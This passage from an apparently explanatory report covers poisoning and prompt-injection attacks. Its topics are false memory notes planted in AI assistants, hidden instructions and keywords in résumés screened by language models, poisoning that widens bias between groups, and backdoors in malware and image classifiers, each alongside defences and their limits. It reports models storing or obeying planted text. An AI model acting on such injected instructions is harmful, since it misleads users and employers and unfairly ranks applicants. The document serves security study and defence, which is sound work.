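| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 62% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 47% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 6% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 59% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 65% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89% | 83% | 95% | 80% |

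The models differed most in whether they stored the false note. Once the note was in its context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still acted on it 60 per cent of the time. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined the steps, the attack succeeded 3 to 66 per cent of the time on related tasks, depending on the model, and at most 5 per cent of the time on unrelated ones. They didn't test triage assistants, but a triage assistant handles similar tasks all day, so a false note about alerts would probably be relevant much more often than one planted in a general assistant.

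The researchers also tried some of the attacks on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false note in 24 of 25 attempts. The researchers had chosen attacks that had already worked, so the test shows that these attacks can also work on real products, but it doesn't show how often a new one would succeed.

Telling the assistant not to store notes from outside documents helped some models more than others. For notes about preferences and behaviour, one carefully refined instruction reduced the share that Kimi K2.6 stored to 6 per cent, but an attack adapted to that instruction raised it to 65 per cent. Gemini and Claude stored none of these notes in either case.

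A company can instead check each note before the assistant saves it. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) proposes a check that considers who supplied the note, what it would change and which systems it could affect. In tests, the check blocked every attack from unverified outsiders, but only because it blocks every note from them. The 1,000 test scenarios, which a language model generated, appear to include no harmless notes from such outsiders, so the tests don't measure how much useful information the rule would discard. The check sends suspicious notes from verified employees to a human reviewer, but it often couldn't distinguish a note that weakened security from a similarly worded one that strengthened it.

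### Who is planting memories?

There is good evidence that people outside research laboratories try to plant memories in AI assistants, but so far they have mostly been advertisers. Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to make an assistant remember the company favourably. All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves, and one was a security vendor. Most of the prompts were instructions to treat the company as a trusted source. An analyst whose assistant stored the security vendor's prompt might get biased advice about security products or threats, even though nobody intended to hide an attack.

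Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants stored the notes. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour.

Criminal use seems to be rarer. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says that mainly researchers still demonstrate the technique and that attackers don't yet use it widely. Attacks may also be hard to spot, because a false note can stay unused for weeks and involves no malware or stolen password for other security tools to detect.

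## Candidate screening: hidden résumé text and corrupted hiring records

Résumé-screening software evaluates applicants using text they supply. It extracts the text from each file, usually sorts it into fields such as skills, employers and education, and compares it with the job description. It then gives each applicant a score or category, and recruiters work from the ranked list.

The simplest tools count matching keywords, and some newer ones ask a language model for a rating. Others turn both texts into vectors (lists of numbers) and measure how closely the two point in the same direction. For a job description J and a résumé R, the score is

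cosine similarity = (J · R) / (|J| × |R|)

Suppose a job requires Python, SQL and cloud skills, and a résumé mentions only Python and teaching. If each vector has one entry per word, in the order Python, SQL, cloud, teaching, then J is (1, 1, 1, 0), R is (1, 0, 0, 1), and the score is 0.41. Adding "SQL" and "cloud" to the résumé changes R to (1, 1, 1, 1) and raises the score to 0.87. The score is the same whether the applicant adds the words in black or white text, because the software reads only the extracted text.

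Samadi, Banerjee and Nilizadeh (2021), in *Attacks against Ranking Algorithms with Text Embeddings*, tested an attack on résumé-ranking tools using 100 real computer science résumés and 50 job descriptions. The attacker knew how the tool worked and added the words that would help a particular résumé most. On average, the résumé rose about 25 places out of 100 when the tool compared word counts, and 16 when it used a neural network that takes account of context. Adding more words didn't always help. Against the neural network, 20 two-word phrases raised a résumé by about 30 places, while 50 phrases raised it by about 28. The attack is evasion rather than poisoning because it didn't change the tool's training data.

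Tools of these kinds can work without a record of whom the employer has hired. Other tools learn from what recruiters and candidates did in the past, and only those can be poisoned through hiring records. In 2018, LinkedIn's engineers described one that ranked members for recruiters and learned from cases in which a recruiter had messaged a member and the member had accepted. An employer can't tell from the phrase "AI screening" which kind it has bought, so it has to ask the vendor whether the model trains on outcomes, which outcomes count as success, and whether the training data includes other customers' records.

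### Two thousand résumés with hidden text

The best evidence of what applicants do comes from the hireEZ study of 196,682 résumés, published in May 2026. The company's staff co-wrote it, and hireEZ now uses both detectors the study describes, so the company has an interest in how well they appear to work.

The first detector applies layout rules to each PDF file to find text that is too small to read, nearly the same colour as its background, or otherwise almost invisible. A language model then reads only the suspicious excerpts and decides whether each is a manipulation attempt or a formatting accident. The second detector gives a model that can read images a picture of each page and the text extracted from the file. The model looks for extracted words that are not visible on the page.

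Both detectors successfully processed 62,029 résumés. Most of the failures occurred because the second detector ran out of time on very long documents. Zhang and colleagues then checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Layout rules only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Page comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
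| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these samples, the researchers estimate that 86.1 per cent of the résumés flagged by the layout rules, and 92.7 per cent of those flagged by the page comparison, contained real manipulation. Many of the layout rules' false alarms came from decorative text, watermarks left by conversion software and unusual headers. The page comparison sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden. It also cost 134 times as much per résumé and took 25 seconds instead of 1.35, so the researchers used only the layout rules on the full collection.

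The rules flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because the detector must have missed some cases, but the count also includes false alarms. If 86.1 per cent of the flagged résumés were real cases, there were about 1,750 of them, or 0.9 per cent of all résumés. The true figure could still be well above 1 per cent. If 2 per cent of the résumés that neither detector flagged had hidden text, there would be about 1,200 more cases, and a random sample of 100 of those unflagged résumés would still have a 13 per cent chance of containing none.

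More than 90 per cent of the flagged résumés contained only hidden keywords or claims, most commonly lists of skills, with no instruction to a language model. General detectors of prompt injection are therefore a poor fit. In a test on 10,000 résumés, 100 of them manipulated, two such detectors caught 5 and 7 per cent of the manipulated ones. A third caught 87 per cent but flagged more than 90 per cent of all the résumés. Once the software has extracted the text, hidden keywords look like the rest of the résumé, so a detector can identify them only from the layout.

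The study's detailed results show the rate of manipulation peaking and then declining, although its abstract reports a noticeable increase in manipulation over the past one to two years. In the collection that goes back to 2019, the rate stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. In the more recent collection, it fell from about 1.5 per cent in mid-2024 to about 1 per cent in late 2025. The estimated number of manipulated résumés in the recent collection still grew, because applications increased faster than the rate fell.

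Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024. But hidden instructions can explain only a little of that rise, since they appeared in about 45 of the 1,037 flagged résumés in the longer collection. In 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening, applicants were already hiding keywords, presumably to get past simpler keyword filters.

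### Does hidden text change the result?

The hireEZ records don't show who got an interview, and the researchers chose not to test manipulated résumés on live systems. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (December 2025), Mu, Liu and colleagues benchmarked language models directly. They asked each model to rate 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job postings as "not a match", "a potential match" or "a strong match". They then added hidden text to each profile and counted the attack as successful if the rating rose.

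The tested attacks used hidden keywords, hidden instructions, invented work experience, and false notices that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. The table gives the attack success rates for some of the models, averaged over four places in the profile where the text could be inserted.

| Model | Keywords | Instructions | Invented experience | False requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
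| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3% | 8.1% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.5% | 39.0% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.6% | 12.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 9.1% | 20.6% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 93.7% | 92.3% | 97.1% | 95.9% |

Keywords, which real applicants use most, were the least effective method against most of the models. They may still help applicants, because many employers run a keyword filter before any language model reads the résumé. Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants are trying to pass this filter. All the models in the table are more than a year old, and current ones may behave differently.

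The last row needs caution because GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning raised its rating more than 90 per cent of the time, whatever the hidden text was. It may follow almost any hidden text, but its ratings may also be unstable. The main results include no control in which the researchers added harmless text or repeated the request unchanged, so some of the successes for every model may be ordinary variation.

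In a smaller but more convincing test, three people with hiring experience rated 61 pairs and unanimously rejected 19. On average, the models classified the candidates in those 19 pairs as a potential or strong match 5.3 per cent of the time without hidden text and 42.2 per cent of the time with it.

Mu and colleagues also tested two defences. The first adds a line to the model's instructions telling it to reject anyone who tries to cheat. The second fine-tunes the model on 10,000 general examples with unrelated instructions inserted, so that it learns to point out text that doesn't belong. The last column of the table shows how often the model accepted applicants who had hidden nothing.

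| Defence | Keywords | Instructions | Invented experience | False requirements | Honest applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 30.6% | 41.1% | 80.9% | 46.2% |
| Warning | 7.9% | 18.8% | 21.0% | 80.7% | 33.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 12.3% | 16.0% | 24.5% | 54.6% | 35.9% |
| Both | 6.6% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 41.1% | 26.8% |

The combined defence reduced the average attack success rate from 42 to 16 per cent, but accepted 42 per cent fewer honest applicants. Part of the improvement may come from the model being stricter and so raising fewer ratings for any reason. For an employer with hundreds of applications for each job, rejecting so many honest applicants could do more harm than the 1 per cent of applicants who cheat.

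*ResumeShield* (Barach, September 2026) reports much better results from a simpler defence. The software puts the résumé between markers that the applicant can't reproduce and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. In tests on 104 artificial documents, 72 of them with hidden or visible instructions, the attack succeeded every time without a defence and never with the markers. Without the markers, three filters that removed hidden text, odd characters and suspicious phrases still let 16.7 per cent of the attacks succeed.

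However, Barach used a simulated screener, not a real language model, and programmed it to ignore instructions between the markers. The success rate of zero follows from that assumption. Barach acknowledges that real models follow such markers only partly and that the result doesn't predict how a deployed system would perform. He argues that the markers should still outperform the filters, but that also depends on how far a real model follows them, which the benchmark can't measure.

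Barach's detector, which is separate from the markers, provides more useful evidence. It caught 68 of the 72 attacks and flagged none of the 32 clean documents. The four it missed were all reworded instructions in visible text. Barach describes this as a dilemma for the applicant. Rewording an instruction avoids a list of known phrases, but the applicant must also leave it visible to avoid a check for hidden text, and a recruiter may then read it. The dilemma is weaker for keywords, because a recruiter can't tell an invented skill in ordinary black text from a real one without a reference or an interview. The detector also can't yet read PDF files, the format of the résumés in the hireEZ study.

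Employers can avoid most hidden text without detecting it, by passing on only the text visible on the page. Detection is still useful for measuring how much manipulated material is already in an archive. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead of rejecting them automatically, because an unusual template can cause a false alarm. Automatic rejection might also affect some groups more than others. In the recent hireEZ collection, the layout rules flagged 1.29 per cent of résumés from Asia and 1.01 per cent from North America, although Zhang and colleagues warn against reading much into the difference.

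### When a hidden word becomes a training label

Hidden text in a résumé can affect later applicants if the person who submitted it advances and a later model trains on the stored résumé and that outcome. Rare words have the most influence, as they do in spam filters.

Suppose the training data contain five honest résumés that list an obscure certificate, and two of those applicants got interviews. If 20 more people add the certificate's name to their résumés in hidden text and 18 of them get interviews, the share of certificate holders with interviews rises from 40 to 80 per cent. The same 20 applicants would barely change what a model learns about a common skill. Applicants who use hidden text mostly add skills that employers ask for, which tend to be common, so ordinary cheating probably has little effect on what the model learns, but a deliberate attacker would choose a rarer term.

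The choice of label can reverse the effect. Suppose the vendor trains on job offers and interviewers reject all 18 impostors they meet. Even if both honest interviewees receive offers, only two of the 25 people on file with the certificate will have received one. The model may then learn to treat the certificate as a bad sign, which harms honest applicants who hold it.

Deleting the hidden words from a stored résumé doesn't fully repair the record. If an applicant got an interview because of hidden text, the cleaned record pairs a weak résumé with a good outcome, and a model trained on it learns that weak résumés deserve interviews. The vendor also has to correct the outcome label or leave the record out of the training data.

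No published study has traced a hidden word in a résumé through a recruiter's decision to a retrained model on a working hiring system. The hireEZ collections contain no outcomes, and Mu and colleagues tested models without retraining them on the results. The closest demonstration is a 2024 paper by Yamashita and colleagues, which Mu and colleagues cite as an inspiration for their invented-experience attack. Yamashita's team used fake résumés to poison models that match job seekers with companies, and could promote or demote chosen companies in the matches. They worked with existing datasets rather than a live platform, and their attack didn't depend on hidden text or on persuading a recruiter. The paper shows that résumés can poison a matching model if they get into its training data, but it doesn't measure how often a cheating applicant's résumé gets there.

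### Poisoning that widens the gap between groups

An attacker may try to make a hiring model reject more people from a particular group, rather than try to help one applicant. US regulators use selection rates to look for this kind of harm. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

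In the invented example below, a model screens 500 applicants from each of two groups. In each group, 200 applicants are qualified.

| | Group A, before | Group B, before | Group A, after | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 160 | 160 | 180 | 140 |
| Qualified and rejected | 40 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Unqualified and selected | 40 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 260 | 260 | 240 | 280 |
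| Selection rate | 40% | 40% | 48% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The model still selects 400 people and is still right 84 per cent of the time, both overall and within each group. But the ratio of the two selection rates has fallen from 1 to 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold, and qualified people in group B are now three times as likely to be rejected as those in group A. An employer that monitored only accuracy would miss this change. To detect it, the employer would have to compare selection rates and error rates between the groups, as in any subgroup test.

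Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, turned this goal into a formula that a computer can optimise. The attacker chooses poison records to make the following total as large as possible on a separate set of clean records:

(total loss on the disadvantaged group, with every correct answer set to "accept") + λ × (total loss on the advantaged group, with every correct answer set to "reject")

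The loss is high when the model's answer differs from the one the attacker set. Maximising the total therefore pushes the model to reject the disadvantaged group and accept the advantaged one. λ is the size of the disadvantaged group divided by the size of the advantaged group, so that both count equally. The attacker starts from real records with reversed labels and adjusts their features step by step, keeping them within the range found in the real data.

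They tested the method on 2,000 artificial records and on COMPAS, a dataset that records whether 6,167 people arrested in Florida were arrested again within two years. In both, the poison widened the gap between groups and had a smaller effect on accuracy. In the artificial data, it did more damage when the groups already differed widely. An attacker who had only a surrogate model also succeeded on COMPAS, but once the poison exceeded about 20 per cent, the results became erratic and accuracy fell enough to attract attention. Poison designed for logistic regression transferred well to support vector machines but had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

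Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, proposed an "anchoring attack" that needs no such optimisation. The attacker picks a real person and adds closely similar records from the same group with the opposite label. In a hiring dataset, the attacker could copy the records of women who got interviews and label the copies "rejected", then copy the records of rejected men and label those "interviewed". The model would learn to reject women similar to those whose records were copied, and to accept similar men.

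They also developed a stronger attack, which optimises the poisoned data to tie the model's scores to group membership. A single setting controls how much the attack also targets accuracy. They tested both attacks on COMPAS, a German credit dataset, and a survey used to predict whether people had ever taken cocaine, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The optimised attack widened the gap between men and women more than any other method they tried, including Solans and colleagues' objective. A conventional attack on accuracy affected the gap much less, so a model can lose accuracy without becoming much more discriminatory.

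These attacks used a large amount of poisoned data. Mehrabi and colleagues measure it relative to the clean data, and they tested ratios from around one poisoned record per ten clean ones to one per clean one. Poisoned records therefore made up about 9 to 50 per cent of the whole training set.

Both papers show changes in disparity mainly as charts, but *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (Van, Du and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for similar attacks on COMPAS. The researchers attacked models trained to keep the gap between two groups' error rates small. They measured this gap separately for people with good outcomes and people with bad outcomes, and used the larger value.

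| Attack on the same model | Accuracy | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 10.8 points |
| Altered features, aimed only at fairness | 90.8% | 19.5 points |
| Reversed labels, aimed only at fairness | 84.7% | 12.0 points |
| Altered features, aimed only at accuracy | 82.8% | 6.3 points |

The most effective attack nearly doubled the gap and reduced accuracy by about four percentage points. Reversing labels, which a dishonest recruiter could do more easily than altering features, reduced accuracy by ten points and barely widened the gap. Accuracy without poisoning was 95 per cent, far higher than models usually achieve on COMPAS, so the records in this experiment may have been unusually easy to classify.

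None of these datasets contains hiring records. COMPAS and the credit data have a few dozen fields at most, whereas a résumé is long free text that may reveal a person's group only indirectly. The experiments show that poisoned data can widen a gap between groups in simple classifiers, but no one has tested whether a realistic amount could do the same in a résumé-ranking model.

### Insiders and inherited bias

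These attacks would be difficult for an outside applicant, because recruiters assign the labels, but much easier for an insider. Solans and colleagues give the example of a developer who deliberately selects training data that disadvantage one group. A recruiter could do something similar without editing the database, by rejecting qualified applicants from a group he or she dislikes. This is poisoning only if the recruiter also wants a later model to repeat the pattern, and the records could look identical either way.

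An attacker may even want to embarrass the employer. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that someone could make a government agency's model look unfair to discredit it. Others could profit by steering decisions in their own favour.

A few insiders would probably poison a far smaller share of the records than the experiments did. A recruiter who handles 500 of an employer's 10,000 applications and wrongly rejects 50 people poisons 0.5 per cent of the records. That might matter if the 50 make up much of a small group, such as older applicants for engineering jobs, but it would hardly matter if the group is large.

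Models can also learn to discriminate without an attack. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after it learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". The tool was trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men. An investigator who found the same behaviour today would struggle to tell from the model alone whether someone had planted it.

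A gap that appears suddenly after one retraining, or that comes mainly from one recruiter's decisions or a batch of near-identical records, is more suspicious than one that has existed for years. Access logs can show whether somebody edited old outcomes directly, but not whether a recruiter entered false judgements through the normal system. Honest recruiters also disagree so often that unusual decisions are weak evidence of tampering. In Mu and colleagues' study, the three annotators agreed on whether a candidate was at least a potential match in only 25 of 61 cases. An employer would need many decisions on comparable applicants to find a biased recruiter, and even then the pattern would not show that the bias was deliberate.

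### The EU AI Act and *Mobley v. Workday*

The EU AI Act lists software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates among its high-risk uses. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, explicitly including data poisoning. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. They must also guard against altered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes, which include some hidden text in résumés.

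Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This happens when a screening system's outputs determine who gets an interview and therefore a good label. The duty applies whether or not anyone intended the bias. Article 10 requires providers to examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

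These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but EU amendments that took effect in July moved the first set of high-risk duties, including those for hiring, to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, Article 15 does not require a vendor to show an employer how it protects its hiring data, although an employer can still demand this in a contract.

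The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. A bank's fraud model therefore isn't high-risk under that heading, even though simulated attacks by thieves have succeeded against such models. Hiring models are classified as high-risk, although nobody has demonstrated an equivalent attack on a working one. This difference makes sense if the aim is to protect people from unfair decisions, but it makes the Act's categories a poor guide to where poisoning is most likely.

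In the United States, the main test of a vendor's responsibility is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes hiring software, in 2023 after employers using its system rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleges that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed much of the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. That order didn't decide whether the tools discriminated, which Workday denies.

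Mobley blames biased training data, among other things, and doesn't allege poisoning. But his case relies on disparate impact, a legal theory based on a practice's effect on a group, which doesn't require proof of intent. So a vendor could face the same kind of claim whether its model learned from a saboteur's false records or an employer's own past decisions.

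## Checking records before training

The EU AI Act will require vendors of hiring software to take measures against the manipulation of training data, but it lets them choose the method. A company can check where its records came from, search them for signs of poisoning, or train the model in a way that limits each record's influence. Every method relies on an assumption about the poison, and an attacker who knows the method can try to violate it.

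| Method | What it assumes | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records and signatures | The original record was honest | A false record that arrives through the normal channel |
| Outlier removal | Poison looks unlike clean data | Poison that imitates clean records or comes in groups |
| Clustering | Poison forms small groups that share influential features | A trigger that mixes influential and unimportant features |
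| Label audit | Similar records should have the same label | False labels that look plausible |
| Retraining test | Each harmful record does visible damage | Many records that each do a little |
| Agreement among models | Poison can't fool all the models | Poison designed against all of them |
| Separate models and a vote | Each record reaches only one model | Records that affect one another |

### Where the data came from

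The first recommendation in *AI Data Security* (2025) is to track the origin of data, or its provenance. The US National Security Agency wrote this guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It advises companies to log the data's origin and all later changes in a signed ledger that allows new entries but no edits to old ones. They should also store a hash of each dataset, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the contents do. Anyone who revises the data should sign the new version. Before each training run, the company should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stop the training and audit the database.

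Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the files at its addresses. The guidance puts the cost of effective poisoning at roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. A developer can detect the change by comparing each download with the curator's original hash. But hashes don't help if an attacker edits Wikipedia just before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, because the hash will match the poisoned version. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. It recommends reviewing edits before releasing a snapshot, but warns that reviewers may miss subtle ones.

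Most poisoned records in fraud, malware and hiring data would have a valid hash. For example, a bank really does receive a thief's payment, so a signed ledger would simply preserve the record of it. The ledger is more useful against an insider who edits old hiring outcomes, because the edit would leave a signed entry.

The guidance suggests asking suppliers for a certificate that their models and datasets contain no known compromised data. Such a certificate doesn't cover undiscovered poison. The guidance describes filtering the training data for large general-purpose models as "a best-effort endeavor".

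It also advises that slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to be natural drift, while abrupt changes are more likely to be an attack. A company that relied on this rule would probably miss an attacker who poisoned a network monitor gradually over several weeks, as in the "Boiling Frog" experiments.

### Records that stand out

Outlier removal discards training records that differ too much from the rest. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five versions on simple linear models. Two measured how far a record was from the average of its class, and a third measured its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour. The fourth looked for records that a model fitted badly, and the fifth looked for records that varied in unusual directions. All five stopped the existing attacks they were tested against.

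With the defences in place, attacks designed to evade them raised the error rate from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron emails and from 12 to 29 per cent on film reviews. The amount of poisoned data was 3 per cent of the amount of clean data.

One way to evade a nearest-neighbour test is to put many poisoned records in the same place. If an attacker submits six identical records, each has five neighbours at a distance of zero, so the test treats them all as normal. This doesn't work against a test based on class averages, because a few records barely move the averages. Against that test, the attacker searches for the most harmful records that stay within its limit.

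The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, so the results are a worst case. But some attackers can pass outlier tests with much less knowledge. For example, a thief can pass them by copying a customer's payment habits.

Removing duplicates would catch the identical records, and clustering can find records that share only a few features. Severi and colleagues' *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* describes a defence that looks for such groups among records labelled harmless. The defence first selects the features that most influence the classification, 4 out of 1,152 for network traffic and 16 out of 2,351 for malware. It groups the harmless records by these features and assumes that the largest group is clean. It then trains a model on that group and all the malicious records, and measures how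 well the model fits each remaining group. It adds the best-fitting groups to the clean set, retrains the model, and repeats the process until the set contains 80 per cent of the groups. It discards the rest.

| Data and detector | Attack success before | Attack success after | F1 score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic, boosted trees | 51–88% | 0–6% | 86–97% |
| Windows programs, boosted trees | 25–99% | 6–21% | 98% |

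The defence worked much less well with a neural network on the network traffic. The F1 score after filtering was only 46 to 65 per cent, and 11 to 32 per cent of the poisoned data still got into the supposedly clean set. The ranges cover several poisoning rates between 0.1 and 5 per cent.

To discard less data, Severi and colleagues also tried keeping the suspicious records but replacing their most influential features with values from clean ones. In the malware tests, this sometimes made the attack more successful. At a poisoning rate of 2 per cent, attack success rose from 59 to 68 per cent, though they ran each of these tests only twice.

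When the detector used boosted trees, the filter missed between 31 and 65 per cent of the records poisoned with a stealthier trigger that imitates ordinary network connections. Severi and colleagues point out that an attacker could also build a trigger partly from unimportant features, so that the poisoned records no longer group together. This would probably weaken the backdoor, but they didn't test it. The defence also accepts every record labelled malicious, so it would miss the altered copies of a rival's program in a defamation attack.

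### Labels that don't fit

A label audit compares each record's label with those of similar records. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reports that how well this works depends on how the defender measures similarity. The paper tests audits on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker changed 1,500 labels and left the images alone. In one version of the attack, the resulting model mistook 99.7 per cent of trucks for deer when a faint pattern covered the image.

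Dey and Islam scored the audits by ROC AUC, the probability that an audit rates a randomly chosen poisoned record as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. A second version of the attack made the model classify dogs as cats. On this version, an audit that compared each image with its 20 nearest neighbours scored only 0.546 using the poisoned model's own features. The model had learned to fit the false labels, so its features for mislabelled dogs resembled those for cats. The same audit scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels.

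The researchers deleted the suspicious images and retrained the model. The best audit compared each image's DINOv2 features with the average for each class. SPECTRE, an older method, searches the poisoned model's own features instead.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Trucks as deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 0.2% |
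| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats | Class averages | 2,728 | 24.3% |

Even a model trained on clean labels mistakes 6.1 per cent of these dogs for cats, so the attack does not account for all of the last figure. In two other versions of the attack, the success rate after the audit was also about 24 per cent.

A better detection score didn't always mean a safer model. On the dog images, a standard method for finding label errors had a slightly higher ROC AUC than the audit based on class averages (0.959 against 0.951). But after the same number of deletions, the attack succeeded 67 per cent of the time with the standard method and 26 per cent with the audit. The scores didn't reflect this difference because ROC AUC covers the whole ranking, while a defender deletes only the records at the top.

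Dey and Islam also gave the attacker the audit's scoring code. The attacker then chose labels to evade the class-average audit, which found only 1.4 per cent of them. The neighbour-based audit found 58.5 per cent of them. But evading the class-average audit weakened the attack. Its success rate fell below about 30 per cent before the defender had deleted anything, and deletion lowered it by only another four or five points.

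These results may not carry over to business records. DINOv2 was trained on web images much like those in CIFAR-10, and a bank may not have a comparable model of payments that is independent of its own labels. Attackers can also supply the neighbours, as in the simulated attack on TikTok.

### Testing what a record does

Nelson and colleagues proposed a test for spam filters called reject on negative impact (RONI). It compares the errors a model makes when trained with and without a record, using test cases with trusted labels, regardless of how the record looks.

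RONI works well against attacks in which a single record does a lot of damage, like the very long messages sent to SpamBayes. It is weaker when the damage depends on many records together. Suppose a backdoor needs 50 poisoned files. Adding any one of them to clean data changes almost nothing, so all 50 pass. Starting with the poisoned data and removing one file at a time doesn't help either, because the other 49 keep the backdoor nearly intact. The defender could test whole batches, but would then reject clean files along with the poisoned ones.

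The test cases also have to include the inputs the attacker is targeting, such as files with a backdoor's trigger. Testing a million files one by one means training about a million models, which is practical only if each model is small.

### A filter made of three models

A company can also train several models on trusted data and accept a new record only if they all agree on it. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz tested such a filter on Windows programs in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026). They used a subset of 12,500 files and reserved 1,400 malicious ones for the attack.

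The attacker didn't know the company's detector or its private data, but used nearly the same features as the detector and trained a surrogate model on public data. The attacker then added parts of harmless programs to real malware without changing what the malware did. These parts were imports (entries in a program's list of outside functions) and whole sections. The altered files entered the training data labeled "harmless".

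| Added to each file | Poisoning rate | Recall | False positive rate | ROC AUC | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.9922 | 0.597 |
| 2 imports | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.9918 | 0.794 |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 0.9927 | 0.674 |
| 2 of each | 5.24% | 93.5% | 2.1% | 0.9927 | 0.678 |
| 5 of each | 6.68% | 93.0% | 1.9% | 0.9924 | 0.701 |
| 8 of each | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.9922 | 0.700 |

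The lightest alteration did the most damage, although it had the lowest poisoning rate. Dolejš and colleagues think this is because the lightly altered files lay closer to the detector's boundary. The alteration itself seems to have hardly mattered, since two extra imports got only 2.9 per cent of malware past the surrogate, which had already missed about 30 per cent of the files unaltered. If the attacker used the files that the surrogate accepted, most of this poison was hard-to-recognise malware with a false label. When the altered files had correct labels, performance remained stable, though the paper gives no figures for this.

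Recall fell from 94.7 to 86.0 per cent, but lowering the poisoned detector's threshold would probably recover much of the loss. ROC AUC barely changed, so the detector still ranked malware above harmless files almost as well as before. But its threshold had risen from 0.597 to 0.794, and it raised less than a third as many false alarms. To find out how much recall a lower threshold would recover, a company would have to compare the two detectors at the same false positive rate, which Dolejš and colleagues didn't do. ROC AUC isn't enough, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too many harmless files.

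The false labels may also have raised the threshold. Suppose a company sets its threshold so that at most 50 of 10,000 files labelled harmless score above it. If 200 of those files are really malware with high scores, the company has to raise the threshold until it misses at least 150 of them. Recalibrating on the same data would repeat the mistake, so the company needs files whose labels it has verified separately. Even then, a new threshold won't undo a targeted attack, which lowers the scores of the chosen files relative to other files.

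The filter combined a byte model based on a file's byte statistics, a content model based on its text and libraries, and a structural model based on its structure. Among files to which eight imports and eight sections had been added, the structural model caught 94.2 per cent, the byte model 25.0 per cent and the content model 18.4 per cent. Together they caught 95.6 per cent, so the byte and content models contributed little. The filter kept 84.5 per cent of clean data.

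The 95.6 per cent figure therefore applies only to the most heavily altered files, which had lowered the detector's recall by less than two percentage points. Dolejš and colleagues give no rate for the files with two extra imports, which did far more damage. They say that the structural model easily detects added imports, but also that attackers do best with minimal changes. They didn't retrain the detector on the filtered data, so the experiment doesn't show how much recall the filter would have saved.

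### Most rejected files are clean

Because poisoned files are rare, most of the files a filter rejects are clean, even if it catches 95.6 per cent of the poisoned ones. A vendor might collect a million new files, 600 of them poisoned. A million files is plausible, since Dolejš and colleagues cite an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
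| Poisoned | 574 | 26 | 600 |
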